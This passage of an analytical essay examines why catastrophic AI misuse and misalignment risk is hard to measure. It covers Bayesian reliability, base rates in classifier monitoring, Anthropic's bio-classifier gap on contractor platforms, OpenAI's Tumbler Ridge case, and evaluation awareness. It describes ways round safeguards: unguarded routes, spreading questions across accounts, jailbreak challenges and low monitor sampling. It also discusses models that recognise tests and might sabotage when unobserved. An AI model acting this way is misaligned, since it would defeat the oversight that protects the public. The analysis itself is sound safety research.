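*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that standard "neutral" priors, such as one that treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, can make the result dangerously optimistic when testers have seen few or no failures, because they add assumptions that nobody has justified. It favours conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the beliefs she can defend (for instance, that she is 80 per cent sure the failure rate is below some bound) and uses the data to update them. The results are more cautious, but they still depend on beliefs that the assessor has to justify.

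### Why a clean record does not simply accumulate

So far we have assumed that p is the same for every conversation. Butler and Finelli made the same assumption for aircraft software, and said the problem would be even harder if p varied over time, because testers would have to estimate it separately for each point in time.

AI companies replace their models often, and a record without catastrophes applies only to the model that produced it. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempt to fix a fault may introduce a new one, that there is no limit on how much less reliable this could make the program, and that the only way to gain confidence in the repaired program seems to be another long run without failure. They also found no way to convert a program's reliability in one setting into its reliability in another. A chat model changes setting in this sense when a company opens it to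 millions of new users or connects it to laboratory equipment.

Inference is also difficult because attackers learn. Someone who wants help with a weapon can keep rephrasing the request until something works and then share the method. A million failed attempts are therefore poor evidence about whether the next one will fail, since it may use a new trick. The attempts are also not independent, because one discovery can defeat the safeguards in thousands of conversations.

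*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) drops the assumption that tests are independent and calculates the lowest confidence in a system that is consistent with an assessor's stated beliefs. As the system passes more tests, this confidence first rises much as the standard calculation predicts, then peaks and falls towards zero. A plausible explanation is that a very long run of passes begins to suggest that the tests all resemble one another, in which case passing the thousandth adds little to passing the first.

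Evidence gathered before conditions changed can still support some confidence in a system. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving vehicle that moves to new conditions. After 200 driving scenarios there without failure, an assessor who began 80 per cent confident in the vehicle would be 84.4 per cent confident. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old conditions raises this to 89.9 per cent. More old evidence would barely help, because the assessor's initial beliefs limit how high the confidence can go. The example is also a favourable one, since adverse situations make up 14 per cent of the old conditions but only 9 per cent of the new. An AI company whose attackers are improving would have less reason to think the new conditions are no worse than the old.

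*CUBICS* (2026) estimates a separate failure probability for each kind of driving situation, so that an analyst can recalculate the total when the mix of situations changes. This could work for ordinary users of an AI service, whose requests fall into fairly stable types, but it would not work for a type of attack missing from the list.

### Why a tiny probability can still matter

Even a failure probability too small to measure may be unacceptable. Littlewood and Strigini report that limiting an aircraft system to one catastrophic failure per billion hours still gives a fleet of 1,000 aircraft about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. They thought a limit this strict was reasonable because the system is likely to be one of many on board.

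For an AI service, expected harm per year is the number of conversations, multiplied by the chance that each leads to catastrophe, multiplied by the harm a catastrophe does. Take the analyst who began at 10 per cent and now gives the dangerous hypothesis a chance of 0.55 per cent. Her average estimate of p is

0.0055 × 1/billion + 0.9945 × 1/trillion ≈ 6.5/trillion.

With ten billion conversations a year, that comes to 0.065 catastrophes a year, or about one every 15 years. If each killed 10,000 people, the expected toll would be 650 deaths a year. About 85 per cent of that toll comes from a hypothesis she now considers very unlikely.

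Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, makes the same point about new airliners. If 90 per cent of certified models have a one-in-ten-million chance of an accident per flight and the other 10 per cent have a one-in-a-hundred chance, a passenger on a new model faces a risk of about one in a thousand. That is 10,000 times the certified figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the certificate is wrong. Strigini adds that safe operation under strict monitoring should gradually reassure people about a new model.

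Operators can limit the harm from a failure while they gather evidence of safety. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company deploys vehicles in stages and uses safe operation at each stage to support moving to the next. This suits car crashes because their number rises with the miles driven. An AI company can also release a model in stages, but halving the number of users halves the risk of misuse only if it also halves the number of dangerous users.

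An obvious objection to the expected-harm calculation is that its inputs are invented, since anyone can produce a frightening total by pairing a made-up probability with a bad enough outcome. Analysts have better inputs for everyday harms. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) combined test failure rates with how common the relevant requests are and how much the resulting harms cost, and estimated the annual liability of a medium-sized platform at around $10,000. Even for everyday harms, such estimates are unusual. Of the 210 safety benchmarks the paper reviewed, 79 per cent reduce safety to a pass or fail rate, and only 36 distinguish between levels of severity. Catastrophes have no record of frequency to use in such a calculation, so their probability has to be estimated from other evidence.

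### Splitting the risk into steps

Nuclear engineers do not wait for reactors to melt down in order to estimate how often they will. They use probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident into a sequence of events and estimates each one separately. As Ziosi and colleagues describe it, a fault tree works backwards from an unwanted event to its possible causes, and an event tree works forwards from an initial failure to its possible outcomes. For misuse of an AI system, a simple version would be

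expected catastrophes per year = N × a × b × c,

where N is the number of serious attempts, a is the chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards, b is the chance that the model's help then makes the difference between a hopeless plan and a workable one, and c is the chance that someone carries out the plan and causes mass casualties.

The best reply to the argument from unseen events is that a probability of one in a billion may be the product of three probabilities of one in a thousand. Testers can show that each of the three is no higher than that with about 3,000 trials in which the event doesn't occur. They would need about 9,000 trials in all, compared with three billion to test the one-in-a-billion probability directly.

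The saving depends on estimating the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task, hoping that one would work where another failed. The programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs were hard for all of them. AI safeguards may behave similarly. A model's refusals and a separate classifier that each miss one attempt in 100 would together miss one in 10,000 if their failures were independent, but one in 100 if the same jailbreaks defeated both.

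Of the four quantities, a has the most data, because testers can attack the safeguards thousands of times and count the successes. Real attackers may be more inventive than the testers, however. There is some evidence on b from capability tests and from trials that compare people working with and without a model, but Anthropic's long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. Trust-and-safety data are mainly useful for estimating N. A team that investigates suspicious accounts learns something about how many people make serious attempts, though only from those it catches. The value of c depends on what happens after the conversation, when someone has to obtain materials, make the weapon and use it. Few people have ever tried, so estimates of c rest mostly on expert judgement.

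Analysts have more evidence to work with in cybersecurity. Ziosi and colleagues describe a framework by Murray and colleagues in which analysts choose representative attack scenarios, split them into steps, and estimate how each step would go without AI. Analysts then use benchmark scores and other indicators to estimate how much AI changes the result. Researchers have applied the framework to nine models of cyber risk. Where records are sparse or absent, Ziosi and colleagues think analysts may have to rely on structured expert judgement, and they note that the limits of such judgement for frontier AI are still underexplored.

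Misalignment risk is harder to break into parts. A company can list the systems its model has access to, and it can stage sabotage to test whether its monitors would notice. But it must rely mostly on judgement to estimate whether a model that behaved well in tests would attempt real sabotage, and there is no relevant historical record for loss of control. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) explains why the nuclear method does not transfer directly. Engineers can calculate the reliability of a power grid from the known failure rates of its parts, but a neural network has no parts with known failure rates, and an AI system may fail in a way nobody anticipated. Assessors using the paper's version of the method therefore give a range, such as an order of magnitude, and write down the assumptions behind it.

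Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can also hide overconfidence, since a few optimistic guesses produce a reassuringly small product. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance that addressed this by barring analysts from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. An AI company could set a similar minimum on the failure rate it assumes for each safeguard.

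Splitting the risk into factors lets moderation figures inform an estimate of catastrophic risk, as evidence about N, the number of serious attempts. But the estimate is no more precise than its least certain factor. If a team shows that it has halved N, its best estimate of the risk also halves. If experts disagree about c by a factor of 1,000, however, the plausible values for the risk still span a factor of at least 1,000.

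## Why rare dangerous use is hard to pick out of heavy traffic

To estimate how many serious attempts people make, a company has to find those attempts among everything else its users write. Every detector makes mistakes, and if dangerous messages are rare enough, almost everything that even a very good detector flags will be harmless.

### Nine true alarms and a million false ones

Suppose a service handles a billion messages a month, and ten of them come from people who are seriously trying to build a weapon. A classifier flags 90 per cent of the dangerous messages (its recall) and 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate). Bayes' theorem gives the chance that a flagged message is dangerous, which is the classifier's precision:

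P(dangerous | flagged) = (0.9 × 10⁻⁸) / (0.9 × 10⁻⁸ + 0.001 × (1 − 10⁻⁸)) ≈ 0.000009.

The classifier raises nine true alarms and about a million false ones, so roughly one alarm in 111,000 is real. An alarm is strong evidence because it multiplies the odds of danger by 900, but those odds started at one in 100 million. If one message in a thousand were dangerous, almost half of the same classifier's alarms would be real. A team that had tested it only on a common problem such as spam would have no reason to expect so few of its alarms to be real.

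At a minute per message, about 110 people would have to work full-time to check each month's flags. Each would see a dangerous message about once a year.

One remedy is to have a second classifier check whatever the first one flags. If it has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, about eight true alarms and a thousand false ones remain. Under the same conditions, a third classifier would solve the problem by leaving about seven true alarms and one false one.

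In practice, two classifiers, like two reviewers, tend to misjudge the same messages, such as a virologist's question about how a pathogen spreads. If the second wrongly flags 10 per cent of the first one's false alarms, 100,000 false alarms remain instead of 1,000. A second check of this kind also cannot catch the dangerous message that the first one missed.

Anthropic ran into this trade-off while monitoring its own models internally for sabotage and deception. Automated monitors scan records of the models' actions, and a further stage filters out common false alarms, so that researchers read only about 50 cases a week. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, this stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two instances it also removed most of the true ones. Similar results in our example would leave about 5,400 false alarms and at most four true ones.

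The monitors also skip much of the traffic. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) lists a sampling rate of 0.2 per cent for one large category of internal traffic in which models use tools. It also reports that all the cyber incidents that recently led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating happened in that category. A monitor that checks one record in 500 will catch, on average, at most one isolated event in 500, however accurate it is.

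### When false alarms are tolerable

Low precision matters less if the response to a flag is automatic and mild. When a classifier flags a biology request to Anthropic's model Fable 5, the system passes the request to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, and nobody has to investigate the user.

Let p be the chance that a flagged message is dangerous, L the expected harm from letting a dangerous message through, and c the harm from wrongly blocking a harmless one. Blocking is worthwhile if p × L is greater than (1 − p) × c. With p at one in 111,000, L has to be more than about 111,000 times c. If wrongly blocking a message causes its sender annoyance equivalent to losing $1, blocking is worthwhile if a dangerous message that gets through does more than about $111,000 of expected harm. It is easy to believe that help with a biological weapon would exceed that threshold.

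Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It expected many false positives and accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier on more detailed rules, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model fell by about 85 per cent in testing. Anthropic also checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful requests and for research with both beneficial and dangerous uses.

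The 85 per cent is a relative reduction, and Anthropic did not publish the false-positive rate or the recall behind it. In our example, an equal cut would leave 150,000 false alarms, or more than 16,000 for each true one, even if recall stayed at 90 per cent. That might be acceptable for rerouting requests, but investigators could not use the flags to find or count the nine people correctly flagged.

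### Why recall is harder to measure than precision

A company can estimate precision from a sample of what it flagged, as Meta does, but recall also depends on what it missed. In our example, the classifier missed one dangerous message among 999 million unflagged ones, and a random sample would almost certainly not include it. If there were 1,000 dangerous messages and the classifier found only nine, the flagged messages would look the same, but recall would be 0.9 per cent instead of 90.

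Even precision is hard to estimate when it is this low. If reviewers checked 10,000 of the million flagged messages, they would probably find no dangerous ones. By the rule of three, they could then conclude only that precision was below 0.03 per cent.

Testers can make up for the shortage of known dangerous messages by writing their own. If they plant 100 in the traffic and the classifier flags 90, they can estimate its recall on messages of that sort at roughly 83 to 95 per cent. The rarity of real dangerous messages doesn't limit this estimate, because testers choose how many to plant.

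Anthropic used a version of this method before it first switched on its stricter weapons safeguards. The *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge in which people tried to get a model protected by an early set of classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four completed all eight. Each of them needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50. On seven of the eight questions, the extracted answers scored lower than those of an unprotected model, partly because people moved on as soon as an answer passed.

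Anthropic also offered rewards of up to $26,000 for jailbreaks that worked across a whole field of dangerous questions, and planned to run its monitoring classifiers on participants' traffic. Since all participants are trying to break the safeguards, it is easy to identify attempts the classifiers miss.

Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers it planned to release might be easier to beat than those in the challenge, because they were smaller and had a lower target for false positives. It also acknowledged that other questions might be easier to jailbreak and that attackers would adapt.

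Planted cases measure recall only against attacks that someone thought to plant. Suppose a classifier catches 95 per cent of attacks like the testers' and 20 per cent of a kind that no tester tried. If real attackers use both kinds equally often, recall is 57.5 per cent, but the tests will show 95 per cent. The result also depends on who does the testing. thezvi concluded from Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources.

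Companies can also estimate how many dangerous users they miss by comparing two ways of finding them. Suppose outside tips lead investigators to four dangerous users, and the classifier had already flagged three of them. That suggests the classifier's recall is 75 per cent for users. If it found nine dangerous users in all, the total would be about 12. Ecologists estimate animal populations in this way. But four users is a tiny sample, and the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 99 per cent. The method also misses people who are good at hiding from both classifiers and informants.

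### The contractor traffic that nobody checked

All these estimates assume the classifier is running. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, its blocking classifiers for biological weapons had not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms. On these platforms, people hired through outside vendors talk to the models and rate their answers.

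The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations with the models. The vendors, not Anthropic, vetted these workers, and many vendors had no screening that could stop even the less sophisticated attackers covered by Anthropic's lower weapons threshold. Anthropic concedes that such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, for instance as a red-teamer.

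The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which switched off both blocking and the logging of flags. The company's records for those platforms would therefore have contained no biological flags, as they would have if the classifiers had worked perfectly and nobody had asked anything dangerous.

After finding the gap, Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, scan everything that people had typed during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from red-teaming exercises, leaving 62. Staff read all 62, along with 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have had both harmless and harmful purposes.

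The scan is only partly reassuring. It flagged about nine transcripts per million exchanges, few enough for people to read every one that had no obvious explanation. But a scan that flags so little may miss more. Even if it caught every dangerous person, finding none among 50,000 is compatible, by the rule of three, with an average of up to three in a workforce of that size. The limit is higher if the scan misses some. Anthropic could estimate the scan's recall by counting how many transcripts with dangerous requests from the red-teaming exercises it failed to flag.

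Red-teaming could also have exposed the gap much earlier. Staff and red-teamers produced 1,135 of the transcripts that the scan rated high risk, so anyone who checked those platforms and found no flags would have had reason to suspect a problem. A planted test message would probably have revealed it on the first day.

Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it wrote that the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Anthropic had not considered the feedback platforms in its previous risk report, published in February while the gap was still open. It has since raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low".

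thezvi now thinks there is a good chance that anyone who claims to have beaten the classifiers went around them rather than finding a jailbreak. This revision seems right, because a company's overall recall depends on its classifiers' coverage as well as their quality. If a classifier catches 90 per cent of dangerous messages wherever it runs, but a fifth of dangerous messages arrive by a route where it doesn't run, overall recall is 72 per cent. Someone who knows about the unguarded route can send all their messages that way, and the classifier will catch none of them.

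Another incident on the same platforms was discovered only because of an outside tip. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that gives programs direct access to the models. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

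### Judging accounts instead of messages

Trust-and-safety teams can object that the billion-message calculation doesn't match how investigators work. They look at accounts, groups of linked accounts and what people have done over time. OpenAI said in October 2025 that its approach "focuses on patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions", as quoted in BGR's *OpenAI Monitors ChatGPT Chats To Keep Everyone Safe*. This approach suits the threat that Anthropic worried about most in 2025, a novice who would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to build a weapon.

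The same example shows why the objection is strong. Suppose the billion messages come from ten million accounts with 100 messages each, and one person wrote all ten dangerous messages. The base rate rises tenfold, from one in 100 million messages to one in ten million accounts. That gain is useful but modest. Combining evidence across an account's messages helps more, because a harmless user might trigger one false alarm by chance but is very unlikely to trigger five.

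The table shows how many harmless accounts the company would flag under three rules. In the middle column, false alarms fall on users at random. In the last column, 10,000 of the accounts belong to scientists who work with pathogens. One in ten of their messages triggers a false alarm, and these make up a tenth of all false alarms.

| Flagged messages needed to flag an account | Harmless accounts flagged, random errors | Harmless accounts flagged, with 10,000 scientists |
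|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950,000 | 870,000 |
| 3 | 1,500 | 11,000 |
| 5 | fewer than 1 | 9,800 |

If the classifier has an independent 90 per cent chance of catching each dangerous message, each of the three rules catches the dangerous account more than 99.9 per cent of the time. If the classifier's errors were random, requiring five flagged messages would almost eliminate the base-rate problem. But much of the problem returns because nearly all the scientists trigger that rule every month.

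Even so, about 66 investigators could check all 9,800 accounts every month if each took an hour, and most scientists would not need another check the next month. The company can also verify researchers in advance. If it verified nine-tenths of them and handled their accounts separately, about 1,000 harmless accounts would be left to check. Anthropic already vets some users by hand and gives them access without the usual blocking. Rarity alone does not make dangerous users impossible to find, at least for a company that can afford the investigators.

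The assumption that catches are independent is less likely to hold. A person with a jailbreak that hides one message from the classifier can probably use it to hide all ten, and then no rule based on counting flags will find the account. Someone could also spread ten questions over five accounts, so that none reaches even three flags. Investigators try to counter this by linking accounts to the people behind them, and Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) gives each actor it identifies a "Generative Threat Group" label. Specialists have also found biological cases that the classifier was designed to let through. But if a careful person leaves nothing that links the five accounts, they still look like five different users.

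Reviewing past requests also requires storing them. Anthropic is moving towards storing data from its most capable models for 30 days, including for customers who had arranged for it to store nothing. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic explains that weapons projects and hacking campaigns may consist of requests that look harmless one at a time, and that it caught several real attacks through compromised accounts only by looking across many requests. Thirty days of data would still cover only part of a project that lasts for months.

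Some dangerous projects might leave no pattern across an account's conversations. In 2025 Anthropic provisionally left threats that did not involve weeks of contact with a model out of its main analysis, though it said it could not be confident about how likely they were. thezvi argues that a capable group might be stuck on only one problem, which a single conversation could solve. The account's history would then add little to what the message itself shows. The value of focusing on accounts therefore depends on whether dangerous users need sustained help, and nobody has observed enough of them to know.

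### Tumbler Ridge

A detector can also find the right person without preventing an attack. In February 2026, a former student killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The death toll was far below any company's threshold for catastrophe, but the case is relevant because OpenAI had found the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, described the company's handling of the case in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. In June 2025 an automated system detected the attacker's account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police because it saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence. OpenAI had a system meant to catch banned users who return, but it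 discovered the attacker's second account only after the authorities released the attacker's name. It then gave that account to the police.

According to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting, the user had described gun violence over several days. Some employees saw this as a sign of possible real attacks and argued for alerting the police, but OpenAI's leaders decided against it.

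By the usual metrics, the June decision counts as a success. The automated system produced a true positive, the reviewers confirmed a violation, and the ban added one to the enforcement count. Better recall would not have changed the outcome, because the system had already detected the violation. OpenAI failed to recognise how dangerous the person was, and later failed to notice that the person had come back.

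It is easier to judge in hindsight whether a user who wrote about violence was dangerous. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) points out that people write about violence for many reasons, including fiction, history, politics and fear. Mint describes a meeting in summer 2025 at which OpenAI staff reviewed about ten cases to decide when to involve the police. In one, a teenager in Texas had spent hours role-playing a shooting at his school and had uploaded a map of the building and pictures of himself with a gun. OpenAI did not report him, and its employees know of no violence he has committed since. It did report a student in Tennessee who appeared to be planning a school shooting.

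Investigators at the meeting wanted to make many more referrals than the 15 to 30 OpenAI typically made each year. The legal team argued for users' privacy, and the company worried that an unannounced police visit could distress a young person and their family.

The base-rate problem also applies here, in a milder form. Suppose reviewers see 1,000 accounts a year that are as alarming as these, and five of the users would go on to attack someone. If OpenAI refers all 1,000, police hear about every attacker but also investigate 995 people who would have hurt nobody. If it refers only those who name a target, a weapon and a date, it might refer 20 people and miss most of the attackers. Choosing a threshold requires a judgment about how many needless police visits are worth one prevented attack, and a classifier can't make that judgment.

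OpenAI has since moved towards referring more people. O'Leary wrote that reviewers now recognise that a user may pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing the target, means and timing in a conversation, and that mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI would have referred the account under the new criteria. The company had begun revising its criteria several months before the letter, but O'Leary does not mention any review of accounts banned under the old ones.

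Families of the victims have filed seven lawsuits alleging wrongful death, negligence, and aiding and abetting the shooting. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia also sued in September 2026. According to a French report, *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes*, the province claims that the attacker used ChatGPT to plan the killings. It wants OpenAI to pay for rebuilding the school and for mental health services, and to release the conversations. The conversations would help outsiders judge how clear the warning was.

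The case also came up at a British public inquiry into the murder of three girls in Southport in 2024. HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry* reports that Brian Fishman, who heads OpenAI's policy on strategic risks, repeated there that the account had not met the threshold for referral, and said that the process had since improved. The inquiry also reviewed a list of more than 30 cases in which attackers had allegedly used AI systems to help with mass-casualty attacks. Such a list could help measure recall, because companies could check how many of the attackers' accounts they had flagged beforehand and how many of those they had referred, but no such list exists for catastrophic misuse.

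On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to police in the third quarter. At that pace it would make over 800 a year, at least 26 times the earlier number. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) points out that OpenAI gave no breakdown by place or outcome and no figure for an earlier quarter. The looser criteria could explain most of the increase, so the count is weak evidence about whether more users are planning violence.

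OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, with anonymised examples and data. To judge OpenAI's referrals to the police, outsiders would need to know what the police found in each case and how many attackers used ChatGPT without being referred. Even the police often won't know whether someone they visited would have attacked without the visit.

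## How moderation learns from errors, and what is missing for catastrophes

If OpenAI refers a user to the police and never hears what they found, it can't tell whether the referral was right. Moderators seldom have this problem with spam or nudity, because they learn of their mistakes within days from complaints, appeals, or posts that turn up in the next sample of views.

### The ordinary loop

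Suppose a new investment scam gets past a social network's classifier. Users report it within hours, and reviewers label the reported posts. Engineers add those posts to the classifier's training data, or write a rule against the phrases the scammers use. The next week's measurements show whether the scam has become less common, and if it hasn't, the team tries something else.

The last step works because the numbers are large. If reviewers find 1,000 cases a week and the fix halves the problem, they will find about 500 the next week. Chance alone would move the count by only about 30, so the team knows almost at once that the fix worked.

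Suppose that a safeguard halves the rate of some catastrophe, from one every ten years to one every twenty. The chance of a decade without a catastrophe rises from 37 to 61 per cent, so such a decade is only about 1.6 times as likely with the safeguard as without it. It would take 60 years without a catastrophe for the evidence to favour the safeguard by 20 to one.

The loop depends on four conditions besides frequent errors. The errors must come to light soon enough for the team to connect them to the safeguards that let them through. The team must be able to trace them to its own service, because it can't correct a classifier for a harm that may have started somewhere else. The company and the public must be able to survive the errors while the team learns from them. And future errors must resemble past ones, or the lessons won't apply.

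Ordinary moderation only roughly meets these conditions. When a service fails to stop a child's abuse, learning from the failure does not undo the harm to that child, but it can help the service protect other children.

### Known images and an unfamiliar video

Hash matching is the clearest example of the loop. Once someone has identified a child-abuse image, a company can block any file with the same digital fingerprint. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), this method accounted for 84 per cent of Anthropic's child-abuse reports in the first half of 2026. A classifier that looks for uncatalogued material produced 2,018, or 13 per cent.

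These shares show how much of the company's success depends on somebody having found the image before. They don't measure how much new material users uploaded, because the classifier may have missed a lot of it.

Facebook's failure in March 2019 shows what can happen without enough past examples. A gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast 17 minutes of it live. *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019) reported that fewer than 200 people watched during the broadcast and that none of them alerted Facebook. The first user report came 29 minutes after the video began, 12 minutes after it ended. The video had about 4,000 views before Facebook removed it, which it did after the police contacted the company. On a service with ten billion views a quarter, those views would add 0.00004 percentage points to prevalence.

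Rosen explained that a detection system needs "many thousands of examples" of the content it must find. Facebook had enough examples of nudity and terrorist propaganda, but very few live broadcasts of mass shootings. He also worried that a system sensitive enough to catch such a broadcast might flag thousands of streams of violent video games, and that reviewers would then miss the real attack among them.

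Facebook's handling of user reports also reflected the emergencies it had seen before. It prioritized reports about broadcasts that had just ended, but only if the reports were of a possible suicide. People reported the Christchurch video under other categories, so their reports followed a different procedure.

The company did much better with the copies. The BBC's *Facebook* describes how the company made a fingerprint of the video so that its systems could automatically recognise similar ones. In the first 24 hours it blocked 1.2 million copies at upload and removed about 300,000 more after they had appeared. Some users kept editing the video to get past the matching, and others filmed it from a television or recorded their screens. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions and began to match the soundtrack as well.

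So the loop started to work within a day, once copies of the video had made the error frequent. An enforcement count for that day would have included 1.5 million removals, all copies of a video that Facebook had failed to notice. Facebook also drew some lessons from the original broadcast, such as reconsidering which reports should get faster review. A company can learn from a single disaster, but only after people have been harmed.

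### What a biological attack would teach

A biological attack planned with a chatbot's help would meet few, if any, of the conditions for learning from errors. Successful biological attacks are very rare even without AI, and Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that no AI-enabled one has happened, which is partly why informed people still disagree about how worried to be.

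The delay would be long. After the last conversation, an attacker might spend months working in a laboratory, where the company cannot observe them. If the company keeps ordinary conversations for 30 days, as Anthropic plans to for its most capable models, it may have deleted the relevant ones before anyone falls ill, unless they were flagged at the time.

Investigators might also struggle to find out who was responsible. Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* summarises a paper by the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an American group that studies biological threats. The commission finds that attribution has improved since the anthrax attacks of 2001, but that the United States is still not fully ready to determine who carried out the next attack. It adds that AI could help with attribution, but could also help someone design a biological agent that existing methods fail to trace.

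Even if the police find the attacker and the conversations still exist, the company would have to work out whether the attack would have happened without its model. The attacker may also have used textbooks, videos and other models, and nobody can rerun the project without the chatbot. A spam team doesn't face this question, because the post itself is the violation.

No one could treat the attack as one error among many to learn from, because an infection can spread far beyond its first target. What the company learned about that attacker's method might also be of limited use against the next attacker, who could choose a different pathogen, model or phrasing of the questions.

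### When a system can recognise a test

With misalignment, even the measurement at the end of the loop may be unreliable, because an AI system, unlike a post under review, might behave differently when it recognises a test. Researchers call the ability to distinguish tests from real use "evaluation awareness".

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in 12 models. They collected 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. After each record, they asked the model up to five questions, such as whether the exchange seemed to have arisen naturally, and calculated the share of answers that pointed to a test. A model's final score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the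 newest model did best in each of the three commercial families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google).

The scores are sensitive to the choice of material. Li and colleagues found that 11 per cent of the variation in how test-like the real records seemed came from which model had produced them, and they had to correct for it. They also measured only what models can do when asked. They did not measure whether a model considers the question unprompted and acts on the answer, which they consider too immature to measure well.

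Researchers can read what models write while they work and look for unprompted remarks about being tested. In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in its tests for scheming. Anthropic reported that the rate of such remarks in a later model, Sonnet 4.5, rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a rate of about 9 per cent for Opus 4.7 in one alignment test. These figures come from different tests, so they do not form a trend.

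A low figure is also only partly reassuring. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that the Beam model mentioned being tested about as often during tests as in ordinary use, except in a test of jailbreaks. That is a good sign that the tests were realistic, but the report cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Apollo concluded its tests could not provide reliable evidence about whether Claude 4.6 was aligned, because the model showed such high awareness of being tested.

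A model's awareness that it is being tested can also make it harder to check whether a fix worked. When OpenAI and Apollo trained models not to scheme, the models acted covertly less often in tests, but they also became more aware of their situation. *The Evaluation Differential* points out that some of the improvement may have come from the models getting better at recognising the test. A spam team that sees measured spam fall after a fix doesn't have to rule out this explanation, as long as spammers can't detect its sampling.

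A test could also exaggerate the danger. Li and colleagues mention that a model might misbehave because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

Making tests more realistic has limited benefit. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, observes that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't do yet. A model with information about how people use it could therefore reasonably infer from the task alone that it might be in a test, even if the setting is convincing.

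Suppose a system meets 10,000 staged opportunities for sabotage in a year and ten real ones. If it knew only those numbers, it should be 99.9 per cent sure that any given opportunity was staged. That belief would make the tests poor evidence of what it would do if it were certain of being unobserved. But the belief might also protect the developer, because a system that behaves well whenever it suspects a test would behave well on the ten real occasions too. This protection fails if the system can tell real opportunities from staged ones, since it could then pass all 10,000 tests and still commit sabotage. Anyone who relies on such tests needs to know how well the system can tell them apart, and a score based on ordinary chats and coding sessions does not directly measure this.

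### Low stakes and high stakes

The loop suits most moderation because most moderation is what Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, calls low-stakes in *low stakes alignment*. A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so people care only about a system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. The system may behave badly for a while when conditions change, but its developers can correct it before the total harm becomes large.

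Christiano also gives a formal version. Let T be the number of decisions the system makes, ρ the most that any single decision can cost, and k the number of decisions that pass before developers can train on the results. The aim is for the total loss, compared with a system that always acts as it should, to grow no faster than

ρ × k × √T.

If ρ is $1 and k is 100, then, ignoring constant factors, the limit is $100,000 after a million decisions, or ten cents per decision. After 100 million decisions it is $1 million, or one cent per decision. The average loss shrinks as the system gains experience, even though it never stops making mistakes. Mathematicians can prove limits like this for simpler kinds of model, but Christiano offers only informal reasons to expect something similar for neural networks.

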